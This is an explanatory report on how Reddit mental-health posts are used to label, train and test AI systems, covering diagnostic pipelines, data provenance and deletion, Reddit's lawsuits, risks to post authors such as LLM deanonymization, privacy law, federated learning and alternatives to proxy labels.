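*MHINDR* uses no labels. It ran 15,474 posts and comments by the 200 most active users in its sample from r/mentalhealth and r/depression through Llama 3.1. The model rated the severity of each entry, identified causes and DSM-5 disorders, and looked for mentions of time. It then merged the results into a summary and a diagnosis for each person, and recommended up to three therapies and five changes in behaviour.

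The system's output shows why the lack of an interview matters. It rated 67% of entries as severe and almost every user as between moderate and severe. It listed suicidal ideation and existential crises as DSM-5 disorders, which they are not. It named seven disorders, including schizophrenia, for one sample user whose summary mentions self-doubt, unemployment and social anxiety but no hallucinations or delusions. A clinician diagnosing depression needs to know how long the symptoms have lasted, but only about 11% of the posts included explicit information about time.

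The recommendations also weren't very personal. The system suggested cognitive behavioural therapy, a standard talking treatment, to 185 of the 200 people. That is probably reasonable advice for most of them, but the system could have given equally reasonable advice without reading their posts.

The developers did not check the system's diagnoses against any outside evidence, such as a clinician's opinion, medical record or questionnaire. They call validation a crucial part of future work, but they also describe the framework as practical for real-time psychiatric assessment and suggest adapting it for a chatbot. They did not fine-tune Llama on Reddit labels, so those labels can't be the cause of the system's mistakes. But it still has the older datasets' basic fault of drawing conclusions about people whom nobody examined.

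### Reddit replies as lessons for a chatbot

Developers of a support chatbot need examples of good replies more than they need diagnoses, and Reddit has millions of replies with votes attached. Takizawa (2026) compared the top-ranked replies to 1,065 posts about depression or anxiety on r/mentalhealth with clinical guidelines from Britain, Australia and the World Health Organization. The concrete advice largely matched the guidelines, and the most common suggestion was to seek professional help. The advice was weaker in complicated family or relationship situations, and in crises it sometimes lacked the urgency or detail the guidelines call for.

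This agreement with the guidelines is better than a sceptic might expect, but it covers only the top reply to each post, and a chatbot's training data may include replies much further down. Advice can also match the guidelines without suiting the person who asked. For example, "see a doctor" agrees with every guideline but may be useless to someone who saw one last week.

Chandra, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning with Lived Experience*, give the best evidence that a model picks up a forum's advice, because they tested the same models before and after training. They used GPT-4.1 to condense the well-received comments under each of 4,455 Reddit posts into a single reply, then tuned three small models on those replies. The share of a model's advice that matched what Reddit users had advised on similar posts rose from 30% to 47% for Qwen 3 and from 32% to 50% for Gemma 4. It barely changed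 (46% to 48%) for the third model, which had already been trained on medical text. Before training, the two general models mostly suggested ways to calm down or see things differently, and afterward they gave more practical tips.

So the advice partly carries over. Chandra and colleagues warn that a closer match with the community is not evidence of safety or efficacy, since communities can also pass on stigma and harmful advice.

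In *LLUMI*, Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) used votes more directly. They tuned Mistral, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on highly rated r/SuicideWatch replies, then trained it to prefer high-scoring replies to low-scoring ones. People recruited online rated the replies from 1 to 5. For safety, the tuned model's replies averaged 4.5, about the same as those of OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, while the original Reddit replies averaged 3.1.

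A model that scores far above its own training examples must get much of its quality from something else, probably Mistral's original training. The raters didn't compare it with untuned Mistral, so the study can't show what the Reddit data added. A more worrying result is hard to interpret for the same reason. On a separate counselling test, the tuned model scored 0.10 for unsolicited medical advice, compared with 0.01 for GPT-4 (lower is better). The Reddit data are a plausible cause, since forum users do give medical advice, but Mistral may already have done so before tuning.

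Votes are also a proxy label. Kim and colleagues point out that people may upvote what is popular, well written or comforting to bystanders rather than what helps the person in distress. Some risks come from the developers' choices. To train a second model, which improves draft replies, the team had GPT-5-nano write examples and told it to avoid recommending crisis hotlines. They intend both models to help human volunteers write, not to answer people in crisis on their own.

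Researchers can also grade chatbot replies without using Reddit. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) selected 610 mental-health conversations from a larger OpenAI benchmark, had clinicians check the selection, and graded 20 models against criteria written by physicians. The leading models were statistically tied. This kind of test can detect bad replies without showing what caused them.

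The cause of such errors is hardest to identify in the big general chatbots. Reddit has licensed its posts to AI companies, so these models were very probably trained on r/depression, along with textbooks, novels and clinical guidelines. If one of them overdiagnoses mental illness, as GPT-4 tended to on ANGST, the forums might be responsible, but so might the wording of the prompt or later training that rewards caution about suicide. A developer could test the effect of the forums by training two copies of a model, one without them, and comparing their mistakes. No such experiment on a large chatbot appears to have been published.

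## Can a dataset's origin be checked, and was its use permitted?

An outsider can usually find out which forum or search phrase determined a Reddit post's label. It is much harder to obtain the same posts or establish that anyone had permission to share them. Much of the difficulty dates from 2023, when Reddit restricted the bulk access that researchers had relied on.

A full record of a labelled post would give its source, its collection date, the person or rule that labelled it, and the terms on which others may use it. The paper on *MindSET*, the large 2025 dataset, covers the first three reasonably well. It gives the archive that supplied the posts, the dates they cover and the kind of search that found statements of a diagnosis. But the 96.4% accuracy it reports for that search comes from earlier researchers, who measured it on a different dataset. The MindSET team applied a modified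 version of those researchers' patterns to later posts.

### From one archive to another

Pushshift was an independent project that copied Reddit posts and comments in bulk and let anyone search or download the copies. Reddit's API lists only about a thousand posts at a time from any forum, which is too few for a study covering several years. Pushshift had no such limit, so it became the usual source for large Reddit datasets.

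*MindSET* mistakenly describes Pushshift as Reddit's official API. The mistake matters because data from an official channel would come under Reddit's own terms. The same passage lists a 2015 collection of tweets among the datasets that relied on Pushshift for their Reddit posts.

In April 2023, Reddit announced that it would start charging for some uses of its API. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, told the New York Times that researchers would still get free access, according to Fortune (2023). The charges began on July 1 and applied to apps that needed high usage limits. Fortune (2023) reported that June that Reddit had told developers most API users would not have to pay. However, Reddit cut off Pushshift's access in May 2023 and later allowed only approved forum moderators to use Pushshift.

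This can make published results hard to replicate. The MindSET team reports that researchers can no longer share datasets built through Pushshift, and says that SMHD's creators confirmed this. Yet the 2026 study of distorted thinking described earlier used SMHD, as did a recent test of models on "external" data. Groups that already have a copy can keep publishing results from it, but other researchers who want to check those results may be unable to get the posts. They would then have to build another dataset, and a different score on different posts would not show whether the original results were right.

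MindSET's solution was to use Arctic Shift, another independent archive. The paper describes its dataset as built directly from Reddit, through an API that fully complies with Reddit's current privacy policies, but the posts again passed through a third party. Changing archives doesn't by itself show that Reddit or the people who wrote the posts gave permission.

### Posts that their authors deleted

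When someone deletes a Reddit post about a diagnosis, the post remains in any archive that copied it before the deletion, and in datasets built from that archive. Each further copy makes the deletion harder to carry out, because nobody has a list of everyone who downloaded the data.

Researchers can avoid some of this by releasing only the posts' identification numbers and letting other teams fetch the text from Reddit. Deleted posts then drop out, but this changes the dataset. Suppose a test set starts with 500 posts by the ill group and 500 by controls. Five years later, users have deleted 20% of the first group's posts and 5% of the second's, leaving 400 and 475. A program that flags every post would get an F1 of 0.67 on the original test set and 0.63 on what remains. Those percentages are invented, but people may well delete candid posts about their health more often than posts about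 cycling.

Removing deleted posts from a dataset makes it harder to replicate exactly, but leaving them in keeps text that users tried to withdraw. A secure system could reduce this conflict by letting approved outsiders run their models on the data without downloading it. Everyone could use the same version, and its maintainers could record each deletion and its date. Someone would still have to maintain the system for years.

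### Duplicates

The MindSET team found that a substantial proportion of the posts in its data were duplicates, and removed them. The duplicates arose because Reddit users often repost the same text to get more attention, and because the matching procedure had assigned some control users to several diagnosed users, so their posts were included more than once.

Leaving duplicate posts in a dataset can inflate a model's test score. If a team randomly assigns 80% of its posts to training and 20% to testing, a post that appears twice has a 32% chance (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) of having one copy in each part. The model can then label the test copy correctly by memorizing the label of the training copy. Merging datasets increases this risk because two older datasets may include posts from the same months of r/depression.

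Google and OpenAI have licences to use Reddit posts, so they may have trained their large language models on posts that researchers later use to test those models. A dataset's makers can't fix this overlap by deleting duplicates, and people outside the companies generally can't check for it.

### How one dataset changed in other people's hands

SWMH is a collection of 54,412 Reddit posts, which its makers labelled by the forum each post came from. In 2021, Ji and colleagues used it as one of the eight labelled datasets on which they tested MentalBERT. It also appeared in the training data for MentaLLaMA.

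Posts from the confessions forum r/offmychest were almost certainly labeled "None" in MentaLLaMA two years later, while Sekaran and colleagues listed "Off My Chest" as a condition in 2026. The same post can therefore be labeled as showing no illness in one paper and as belonging to a mental health category in another.

Readers can work out where the label came from by comparing all these papers, but someone who downloads only MentaLLaMA's question-and-answer version sees "None" and a plausible explanation written by ChatGPT, with no sign that the label began as the name of a forum. Public data-sharing sites also make it easy to merge several such files, and Pall and Yadav's training posts came from one of these combined datasets. Tracing a post in a merged file to its origin depends on the notes each earlier uploader kept, and a researcher who finds an error in one source has to find every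 file that includes that source.

Some creators control copies much more strictly. Mathur, Lustig and Kaziunas (2022), in *Disordering Datasets*, applied for three datasets that a research community had used in its annual contests, and disguised the names of all three. One, made for predicting suicide risk, contained about 1.5 million Reddit posts by 10,000 users. To get it, applicants had to send its creators a letter from an ethics board and a signed agreement on confidentiality and use of the data. Creators who require this know who has their dataset and can write to them about an error or a deletion. But a journalist, or a former patient who wants to check the labels, will probably not have an ethics board to write the letter.

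### What Reddit permits

Reddit set out its position on outside use of its content in May 2024. Axios' *Reddit CEO* (2024) reports that businesses would have to negotiate paid deals and agree to restrictions, including bans on archiving content that users had deleted and on building user identities for background checks. Researchers might get free access, with limits. ZDNET's *Why Reddit's new content policy is a big win for your privacy* reports that any commercial use, including training AI, required a contract, and that Reddit was still selling users' data.

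Free access for researchers has been slow to arrive. Reddit announced a partnership with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds tools for analysing private data. OpenMined's *Announcing our Partnership with Reddit to Expand Privacy-Preserving Researcher Access* describes secure environments where academics could study Reddit data, but calls the work early-stage. Such environments are roughly what researchers would need to replicate studies. In August 2024, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to Reddit about researchers' access, noting its record of providing data and its April 2023 restrictions. According to Snurb's (2025) notes, *Ethical Approaches to Working with Reddit Data*, Ari Stillman, who studies Reddit data, reported at an October 2025 conference that the promised research programme had still not materialised.

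Reddit has more developed arrangements for commercial users. It has licensing agreements with Google and OpenAI, and Google reportedly pays $60 million a year, according to The Decoder. Reddit requires licensees to connect to a "Compliance API", which notifies them when users delete posts or comments, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Sues Anthropic For Allegedly Scraping Data To Train Chatbot*. A licensee can then remove the deleted text from its stored data, but removing its influence from a model that has already trained on it is much harder.

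Reddit can sell these licences because users grant it broad rights when they post. *Your personal data is used for automated decision-making, profiling or AI training* (Dr_Jeff, May 2026) quotes a clause in Reddit's terms that includes the right to use people's content to train AI. The clause does not settle whether users who agree to it have given meaningful consent.

Permission to use a post does not make its label right, because the licence covers the text and whoever builds the dataset adds the label later. If a company pays for every post in r/depression and labels everyone who posted there as depressed, it will mislabel people who wrote because they were worried about a spouse, just as it would if it had copied the posts without paying. A psychologist could also label a set of posts carefully and still have no right to distribute them.

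### The lawsuits

Reddit has sued several companies that it says took posts without a licence. The two main cases rest on different areas of law.

| | Reddit v. Anthropic | Reddit v. SerpApi, Perplexity and others |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Where the case is | California state court | Federal court in New York |
| Alleged conduct | Bots copied posts from Reddit's site to train the chatbot Claude | Companies got past Google's barriers to copy search results that contained Reddit posts |
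| Main legal basis | Breach of Reddit's user agreement, with related state claims | A federal ban on bypassing controls on access to copyrighted work |
| Latest major ruling | March 2026: the case belongs in state court | July 2026: most of the federal claims can go ahead |

In the first case, Reddit alleges that Anthropic made a false statement about its bots and that they visited the site more than 100,000 times in the following months. The Decoder reports that Reddit wants damages and an order to delete models and datasets that contain its content. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic disagreed with the claims and said it would defend itself "vigorously".

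So far the argument has mostly been about which law applies. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that the dispute was essentially about copying and that copyright law therefore replaced Reddit's state claims. A state claim survives this argument if it has an extra element that makes it different in kind from a claim about copying. Judge Trina Thompson found that all five of Reddit's claims had such an element, because they concerned how and why Anthropic entered the site, the promises in the user agreement and Reddit's duties to its users.

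She sent the case back to San Francisco. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* that this matters to AI companies because fair use, the defence that has helped them in cases about books, applies to copyright claims and not to breach of contract.

The order states that Reddit's user agreement binds Anthropic but does not decide who wins, and Rijo notes that the statement rests on allegations Anthropic has not yet had to answer on the merits. At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer agreed that the user agreement allows bots onto the site but not scraping, meaning automated copying, and described Reddit's contract theory as "an allegation of a bargain".

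The New York case is less direct because Reddit says the posts came from Google. SerpApi sells a tool for collecting Google's search results, and Perplexity runs an AI search engine that answers questions using live web content. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) accuses them, along with Oxylabs and AWMProxy, of "industrial-scale, unlawful circumvention" of SearchGuard, a Google system that tries to distinguish people from automated programs. Reddit relies on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted work.

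The defendants have a reasonable argument that public posts should stay public. Perplexity (2026) points out that anyone can read them without a password, that users own what they write and that Reddit holds only a non-exclusive licence. It also says that SearchGuard lets any human see the same results, and that Reddit doesn't allege that Perplexity itself scraped anything. SerpApi's founder, Julien Khaleghy, says that people posted "publicly, freely, and in good faith" and that Reddit now wants to make money from their work (SerpApi, 2026). Oxylabs says that no company should claim to own public data that does not belong to it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping*.

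Mike Masnick, who writes about technology law, argues in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped* (2026) that efforts to charge AI companies for access to the open web end up locking out everyone else too. The academics who lost access in 2023 are a fair example.

Reddit argues that being able to read a post does not give anyone permission to copy billions of them. In its *Plaintiff's Consolidated Response in Opposition* (2026), it says the copying deprives it of licence fees and prevents it from ensuring that deleted content is gone. It also claims copyright in tens of thousands of posts that it wrote and in its arrangement of everyone else's. Reddit's large financial interest in the outcome makes its argument about deletion less persuasive, but the concern can still be valid, because someone who regrets a post about suicide is better off if the companies holding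 it at least receive a deletion notice.

At the end of July 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of Reddit's federal claims proceed. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), he held that a barrier can control access even if people can get through it, just as a door with facial recognition can open for residents and stay shut for others. He also accepted that Reddit had adequately alleged harm to its reputation, partly because its deletion feature helps people speak candidly about subjects such as mental health. He was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so he had to assume that Reddit's factual allegations were true.

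He dismissed two of Reddit's state claims, unjust enrichment and unfair competition, because he considered them complaints about copying. Judge Thompson had allowed claims with the same names to proceed. The outcomes probably differ because Anthropic allegedly took posts from Reddit's own site, where a user agreement applied, while the New York defendants allegedly took them from Google's results pages.

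Neither court has decided whether a company may train a model on public posts without permission, and neither case involves an academic dataset. If Reddit wins in California, it could probably use the same contract argument against researchers who scrape the site in breach of its terms. A researcher who downloads an old archive from someone else may never have visited Reddit, so even a clear win for Reddit might leave the status of most existing mental-health datasets unsettled.

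## What do the people who wrote the posts risk?

A licence from Reddit protects a company from being sued by Reddit but does little for the people who wrote the posts. Reusing posts from r/depression could harm them in four ways. A reader could trace a post to the account, and perhaps to the person behind it. Software could infer an illness that the writer never mentioned. Researchers could label the writer ill by mistake. Members who feel watched could stop using a forum that they and others depend on. There is good evidence that people can trace posts, but much less evidence about the other harms.

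### Tracing a post to its author

Researchers often print a few posts to illustrate their findings, and readers can often find the originals with a search engine. In *Don't quote me*, Ayers, Caputi and colleagues (2018) examined 112 health papers that used Twitter data. Of these, 81 quoted at least one tweet, and the team found the account of someone quoted in 68 of the 81 (84%). Usernames appeared in 23 of the 112 papers, some of which may be among the 81. Only one paper reported that the people it identified had agreed to be identifiable.

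Rewording a quotation often fails to hide its source. Reagle (2022), in *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research*, searched for the Reddit posts behind 22 research reports. He found posts from all three reports that quoted word for word and from 11 of the 19 that claimed to reword. One report had only added an adjective to a 20-word phrase. The better-disguised reports had mostly drawn on many forums or reworded heavily, and one team had tested its own rewording. Reagle also cites a review of 727 Reddit studies, in which 207 used direct quotations and 18 said they had paraphrased.

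Someone who finds an account can read everything else it has posted, but doesn't learn its owner's name. Reagle did not try to identify anyone and knows of no case in which a research report led to harm.

People often try to withdraw sensitive posts. Reagle (2023), in *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*, checked submissions to 14 forums, including r/depression and r/SuicideWatch, about five months after the sampling period began. Users had deleted 32% of them, compared with 20% in technology forums. Reagle also interviewed 30 people who had deleted posts from advice forums. Most weren't very worried that copies might survive elsewhere, as long as nobody could easily link the copies to their identity or other activity. Only about 7% of the people contacted replied, so the interviews may have missed the most cautious users.

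Language models are making it easier to connect an account to the person behind it. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed obvious identifiers or split one person's posts in two, then measured how often models could match an account to a person or to another account of the same person.

| What the models had to match | Share of people correctly matched | Share of the models' guesses that were right |
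|---|---|---|
| Users of Hacker News, a technology forum, to their real names | 67% | 90% |
| Two small groups of Reddit users to their real names | 25–52% | 72–90% |
| LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | 45% | 99% |
| Earlier and later posts by the same Reddit user | About a third | 99% |
| The same Reddit user's posts in different film forums | 3% | 99% |

On the LinkedIn test, an older method without language models matched only 0.1% of people. Finding a real name cost one to four dollars per profile.

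These figures probably overstate the danger to a careful poster. The Hacker News users had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, and Lermen and colleagues point out that people who care so little about anonymity are easier to identify than average. The team chose not to try to identify Reddit users who were actually anonymous, for ethical reasons, and it did not test mental-health forums.

People who write more are easier to identify. In the film forums, when the team accepted guesses that were right 90% of the time, the models matched 3% of people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A throwaway account with a single post about suicide therefore gives a model little information for identifying its owner. But rules like SMHD's minimum of 50 posts per person select the people a model could identify most easily.

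### Inferring an illness that someone never mentioned

This harm can affect people who have never written about their health, because developers build classifiers to use on people outside the training data. A poster's consent to be in a dataset could not cover those people, even if researchers had asked for it.

Some evidence, including the results of Eichstaedt and colleagues' Facebook model, suggests that such inferences are possible. De Choudhury (2025), in *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes*, describes an earlier model that used the Twitter archives of nearly 400 people to predict depression before its reported onset, with just over 71% accuracy.

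An insurer or employer might want to use a model like this. In one paper quoted in a 2023 review of the field, researchers warned that insurance companies could be motivated to infer people's conditions automatically, but published evidence that any insurer has done so is hard to find. The models' inaccuracy protects people only partly, because an employer who trusted one could still expose some people who are ill and would misjudge many others.

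Linking a person's accounts can also reveal an illness they have kept private. *Ethical Research Protocols for Social Media Health Research* (Benton, Coppersmith and Dredze, 2017) gives the example of a person with a public Twitter persona and a less identifiable account on a mental-health forum. A researcher who links the two could reveal the person's condition to everyone who knows them on Twitter, even though both accounts were public.

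### Being labelled ill by mistake

Label errors are common, and when few people are ill, even a fairly accurate classifier flags mostly healthy people. A wrong label in a research dataset without names may never affect anyone, but it can harm a person if somebody traces the record to them. If the label came from a joke about schizophrenia, the record may contain only the word "schizophrenia" and not the joke.

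The person would have little chance to object. Of the 129 papers in the 2023 review, only 10 mentioned any plan to report results to the people studied or their communities.

Researchers' wording can make doubtful labels sound more certain, as the name "Clinical Group" did for people in SMHD who reported their own diagnoses. Chancellor, Baumer and De Choudhury (2019), in *Who is the “Human” in Human-Centered Machine Learning*, studied the language of 55 papers that predicted mental health from social media. Individual papers often described people in conflicting ways, for example as patients with a disorder and as data for training a model. Chancellor and colleagues warn that this can dehumanise people and increase stigma. No study appears to have followed up people whom a research dataset mislabelled, so nobody knows how often the mistake has harmed anyone.

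### Losing the forum

Members could lose helpful support if they stopped posting. De Choudhury describes a study of Reddit mental-health communities that compared similar people who had received different kinds of comments. Those who received comments that raised their self-esteem or made them feel part of a network were less likely to express suicidal thoughts later. The groups may have differed in ways the study did not measure, but the result suggests that the replies help.

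Nobody appears to have measured whether research drives members away. In Hudson and Bruckman's 2004 study of chatrooms, members often threw out researchers who announced that they were recording, so some people do dislike being watched. r/cripplingalcoholism, one of the forums in a well-known suicide-risk dataset, went private in early 2022, but forums go private for many reasons.

We have better evidence about what people think of such research, mostly from Twitter. Reagle describes a survey of 368 users in which few had known that researchers could use their public tweets, and a majority thought that researchers should need consent. Their views depended heavily on who was doing the research and what it was about. Golder, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) reviewed 17 studies in *Attitudes towards the ethics of research using social media* and found similar themes, including the benefits people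 expected from the research and the researcher's affiliation.

Redditors may be more careful about privacy because pseudonyms are normal on Reddit, but Reagle found no comparable survey of them. Members also can't feel watched because of studies they don't know about, so the risk to the forums would grow if more people learned how researchers use their posts.

### Why ethics boards often stay out

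In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) checks research on human subjects. Under the federal definition, which Benton and colleagues quote, a human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains data through intervention or interaction, or obtains identifiable private information. A researcher who downloads public posts doesn't interact with anyone, and many boards conclude that the posts aren't private.

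Research that involves human subjects may be exempt from full review if it uses existing public data, but researchers must apply to the review board for the exemption. Research without human subjects needs no approval. Even specialists are unsure where the boundary lies. One anonymous reviewer of the paper by Benton and colleagues thought that online data might not qualify for an exemption if it included account names, while another thought that health research on public posts did not involve human subjects.

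Ethics review boards also differ in what they allow. *Investigating the Data Management and Practices of Computing Researchers* reports Eickman's interviews with six American academics who build mental-health systems. They described uneven rules, and one was frustrated that putting data into a chatbot seemed to be forbidden in one project and allowed in another. Six interviews are too few to show how common this is.

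Benton and colleagues recommended that researchers do more than the rules require:

- Obtain consent where possible. Where a dataset covers millions of people, publish a statement about the data and its uses, and let people opt out.
- Keep the labels in a separate file from the posts, restrict access to both, and use computers with no outside connection for the most sensitive data.
- Remove usernames from papers and talks, and paraphrase sensitive posts or invent examples.
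- Share sensitive data only with researchers who accept the same protections.
- Expect full review for any study that contacts users or changes what they see.

They also encouraged researchers to share data where the risk is low, because others need it to check results.

*A Systematic Review of Ethics Disclosures in Predictive Mental Health Research* (Ajmani, Chancellor and colleagues, 2023) checked 129 papers from 2013 to 2022 for 13 kinds of disclosure. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

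| What the paper mentioned | Papers (of 129) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Who was included in or excluded from the data | 124 | 96% |
| Changes to personal details in examples or quotations | 105 | 81% |
| Whether the data were public or private | 91 | 71% |
| Possible harms | 65 | 50% |
| An ethics board | 50 | 39% |
| Removing identities from the data | 43 | 33% |
| Consent, or why the researchers did not seek it | 31 | 24% |
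| How the researchers stored the data | 12 | 9% |
| A plan to inform the people studied | 10 | 8% |

A paper counted even if it mentioned the subject only to say that the researchers had not sought approval, so the table probably overstates how much protection people had. But some researchers may have taken precautions without writing about them. The most common disclosures are the ones other teams need to repeat an experiment. The average paper made about five of the 13 disclosures in 2013 and about seven in 2022.

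Some papers argued that asking users for consent could be coercive. Ajmani and colleagues found no further justification for this claim and pointed out that consent normally protects against coercion. A stronger objection is that contacting people can alarm them. When Reagle first wrote to people who had deleted Reddit posts, one of the first three to respond wondered whether Reagle was stalking users' message histories. The opt-out statement avoids this problem but only helps people who happen to find it.

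### What the law covers

The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers, the companies that process their claims, and contractors that handle patient data for them. Reddit is none of these. HIPAA protects a doctor's record of a patient saying they are depressed, but it generally doesn't protect the same statement posted on r/depression. One researcher Eickman interviewed described this oddity by saying "this is not health data, but it's health data."

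The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats health data as a special category, whoever holds them, and organisations may not process them unless an exception applies. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". The regulation applies to research groups based in the EU and to some outside it that monitor people there.

EU courts and regulators have read that exception narrowly. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that visiting a website does not make the visit public in this sense, and that clicking a "like" button does so only if the user knowingly chose settings that show the click to an unlimited number of people. In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), it held that a man who mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event did not allow Facebook to use other data about his orientation by doing so. The European Data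 Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, advises considering a site's default settings, how visible the page is, and whether the person published the information or someone else inferred it.

The person who wrote the invented r/depression post published the sentence "I was diagnosed with depression in college", so the exception may well cover it. But they used a pseudonym, and no court appears to have decided whether a pseudonymous post makes a named person's illness public. Even if the exception applies, the researcher still needs one of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data.

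A model's guess that somebody is depressed probably counts as health data under the GDPR, which defines health data as information that reveals a person's health status. The Court of Justice has included information that reveals it indirectly. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines were health data even though the customer might have been buying for someone else. The European Data Protection Board's guidance on social media similarly treats sorting people by political or religious belief as processing sensitive data, whether or not the guess is right. By the same reasoning, a wrong label of depression would be health data too. The exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public" is unlikely to cover a diagnosis the person never published.

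The GDPR also allows scientific research on sensitive data where EU or national law permits it with safeguards. A company that wanted to screen its customers would find this exception much harder to use.

All of this applies only if somebody could identify the person. Under the GDPR's preamble, that depends on the means reasonably likely to be used, including their cost and the technology available. If a language model can identify the person behind an account for a few dollars, more pseudonymous Reddit data should count as personal data than when the same search took an investigator hours.

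### Training without pooling the posts

Researchers could reduce some of these risks by never gathering the posts in one place. Abdelkadir, Ratnam and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of doing this in *FedMental*.

In federated learning, a central computer sends a copy of the model to each person's device. The device trains the copy on that person's posts and sends back the changes to the model's parameters. The central computer averages these changes and repeats the process. The posts stay on the device, but an attacker may still be able to recover some of the data from the trained model.

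Differential privacy adds a mathematical guarantee. The software limits how much any one person can change the model and then adds random noise. If two training runs are identical except that one includes a particular person's posts, the probability of any result can differ between them by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a tiny allowance. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. The factor is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 5 × 10²¹ when ε is 50, which is so large that it guarantees almost no privacy.

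The team simulated both methods on existing datasets, treating each user as a separate device. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over the at-risk and control groups, for detecting suicide risk among Reddit users.

| Training method | F1 |
|---|---|
| All posts in one place, best model | 85 |
| Federated, best model | 84 |
| Federated with differential privacy, ε = 100 | 69 |
| Federated with differential privacy, ε = 50 | 66 |
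| Federated with differential privacy, ε = 10 or less | 31–32 |

A program that labeled everyone as not at risk would also score 32. The model therefore became useless well before the privacy guarantee became strong. On a related task, detecting depression on Twitter, the team found that the noise hid the rare words most useful for detection. With ε = 10, the model relied on words such as "Egypt" and "penguins".

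In the table, federated learning without noise performs almost as well as training on pooled posts, but the table uses the best of 12 federated settings for each model. When the team repeated one setting five times with BERT, F1 averaged 67, compared with 81 for BERT trained on pooled posts. The loss in performance therefore depends a lot on choices that a developer would have to get right in advance.

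*How Much User Context Do We Need?* (2022) reports more promising results for differential privacy. On both Twitter and Reddit data, it found that using more of each person's posts can keep a suicide-risk model useful with acceptable privacy.

Neither method improves the labels. In the simulation, every user already had a label. In real use, each device would need one before training could start, and the obvious way to get it is to ask the device's owner to fill in a questionnaire. The owner would then know about the study and could refuse.

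### The case for doing the research

Researchers accept these risks because many people who are ill get no help. According to De Choudhury, most Americans who meet the criteria for a mental illness are untreated or undertreated. *How Much User Context Do We Need?* reports that 80% of patients at risk of suicide receive no medical treatment. Benton and colleagues argue that doing too little research also leads to deaths in the United States, where more than 40,000 people a year were dying by suicide.

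The most encouraging results De Choudhury describes don't depend on labelling strangers. In one project, more than 350 patients with psychotic disorders agreed to share their Facebook archives and medical records. A model trained on such data detected 79% of relapses a month in advance, with a specificity of 71%. In another, a team working with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention combined social media with search, economic and health-service data to estimate the weekly number of suicides nationwide, which didn't require diagnosing any individual. Official figures arrive one to two years late, and the combined model roughly halved the weekly error of estimates based on past deaths alone.

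But the patients in the relapse project were already in care, and studies that ask for consent don't recruit everyone. Most of the emergency patients whom Eichstaedt and colleagues approached did not end up in the final sample. Defenders of public data can fairly say that a study limited to volunteers will miss many of the people whom services also miss. Researchers can still ask some of those people for consent, as Kelley and colleagues did when they recruited Twitter users without requiring them to be patients.

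## What data would be good enough for clinical use?

Before a clinic relies on a model, someone should test it on people like the clinic's patients, each with a verified diagnosis. The training data can be rougher. Wrong training labels make a model worse, but the test will reveal this if its own labels are correct.

Few existing datasets could serve as such a test. *Methodologies for Monitoring Mental Health on Twitter* (Di Cara, Maggio and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 164 studies and found 119 adequately described datasets. Only 16 of these included independent information about the users' mental health, and 68 were labelled using neither such information nor any clinical input.

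Khoo, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning for Multimodal Mental Health Detection*, judge a data source by whether it reflects real behavior, whether anyone can verify its labels, what it costs, and whether the public accepts it. Reddit posts are cheap, but their labels are hard to verify. Every alternative has a different mix of strengths and weaknesses.

### The alternatives to proxy labels

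Clinicians can label Reddit posts, but the resulting datasets are small, with 1,484 posts in *ReDSM5*, 2,876 in ANGST and 600 in the test set of *CRADLE Bench*. These labels suit tasks that concern the post itself, such as spotting a suicide plan. They are not verified diagnoses, because the clinician can't question the writer.

People can also donate their posts and answer questions about their health. OurDataHelps, an American project, collects social media histories from volunteers who also report on their mental health, including any suicide attempts. In 2021, teams in a research contest analysed some of its donated tweets inside a secure computing system, so nobody had to download them. Kelley and colleagues' study of 1,006 Twitter users and Rai and colleagues' study of 868 Facebook users also combined participants' posts with their answers to health questions. A questionnaire takes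 minutes and can reach people who have never seen a doctor.

Linking posts to medical records, as Eichstaedt and colleagues did, gives labels from clinicians, but it counts anyone who never sought care as healthy. Recruiting participants is also hard. Only about 10% of the emergency patients the team approached agreed and could log in to Facebook.

Clinical interviews give the best labels, but each one takes a trained interviewer one or two hours. Therapy transcripts contain far more of each patient's own words, but researchers rarely get many transcripts. Sentio University's *New Sentio Collaboration Study* describes a 2026 study of 751 recorded sessions from one counselling centre.

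Synthetic text is cheap to produce and exposes no patient's private information, but its labels can't be checked against a real patient. If a developer asks a chatbot to write an interview with a severely depressed woman, the label "severe" comes only from that request. A detector trained on such interviews learns what the chatbot associates with depression. Invented patients are more useful for testing how a system responds to rare and dangerous situations. MIT researchers described this use to US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advisers in November 2025, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

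| Source | Size of the examples | What the label rests on | Main cost | Who is missing | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts labelled by clinicians | 600 to 2,876 posts | An expert's reading of the text | Experts' time | People who don't post | Authors have usually not consented |
| Donated posts with a questionnaire | About 900 to 1,000 people | The person's own answers | Recruitment | People who won't share | Consent |
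| Posts linked to medical records | 683 people | A clinician's code | Recruitment and record access | People who never sought care | Consent, but very sensitive once linked |
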